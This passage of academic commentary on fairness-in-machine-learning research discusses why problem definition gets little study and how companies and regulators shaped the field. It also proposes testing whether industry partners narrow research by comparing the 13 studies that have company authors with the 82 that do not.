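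Computer science's own habits would explain why so few studies examine how a team defines the problem. Better data would do little to change this, since a researcher with a perfect dataset could still use the label column as the definition of "qualified". The timing also supports this explanation, because Selbst and colleagues described the abstraction traps in 2019, before New York passed its hiring law or the EU passed its AI Act.

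In Narayanan's history of the field, companies also came to influence it late. In his account, computer scientists liked fairness because it gave them clean technical problems, legal scholars liked the new puzzles it raised in existing law, and journalists found that readers understood discrimination immediately. Companies then adopted the idea because it threatened them less than calls for deeper reform. The field was already narrow by then, though companies may have helped to keep it that way. Regulators arguably influenced the field earlier, because the four-fifths rule is much older than the research and shaped one of its first formulas.

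Researchers could test the partners' effect more directly by comparing the 13 studies with company authors to the 82 without. Nepomuceno and Petrillo have released their materials, so the comparison would take little work. If partners narrow research, the 13 should rely more on group metrics and try less often to explain bias. With so few studies, though, only an extreme difference would stand out. About 22% of all the studies tried to explain bias, and at that rate there is a 4% chance that none of 13 would. A better design would compare what the same researchers published before, during and after a project with a bank or vendor. That would show whether partners change what researchers study or mostly choose researchers who were already working on metrics.
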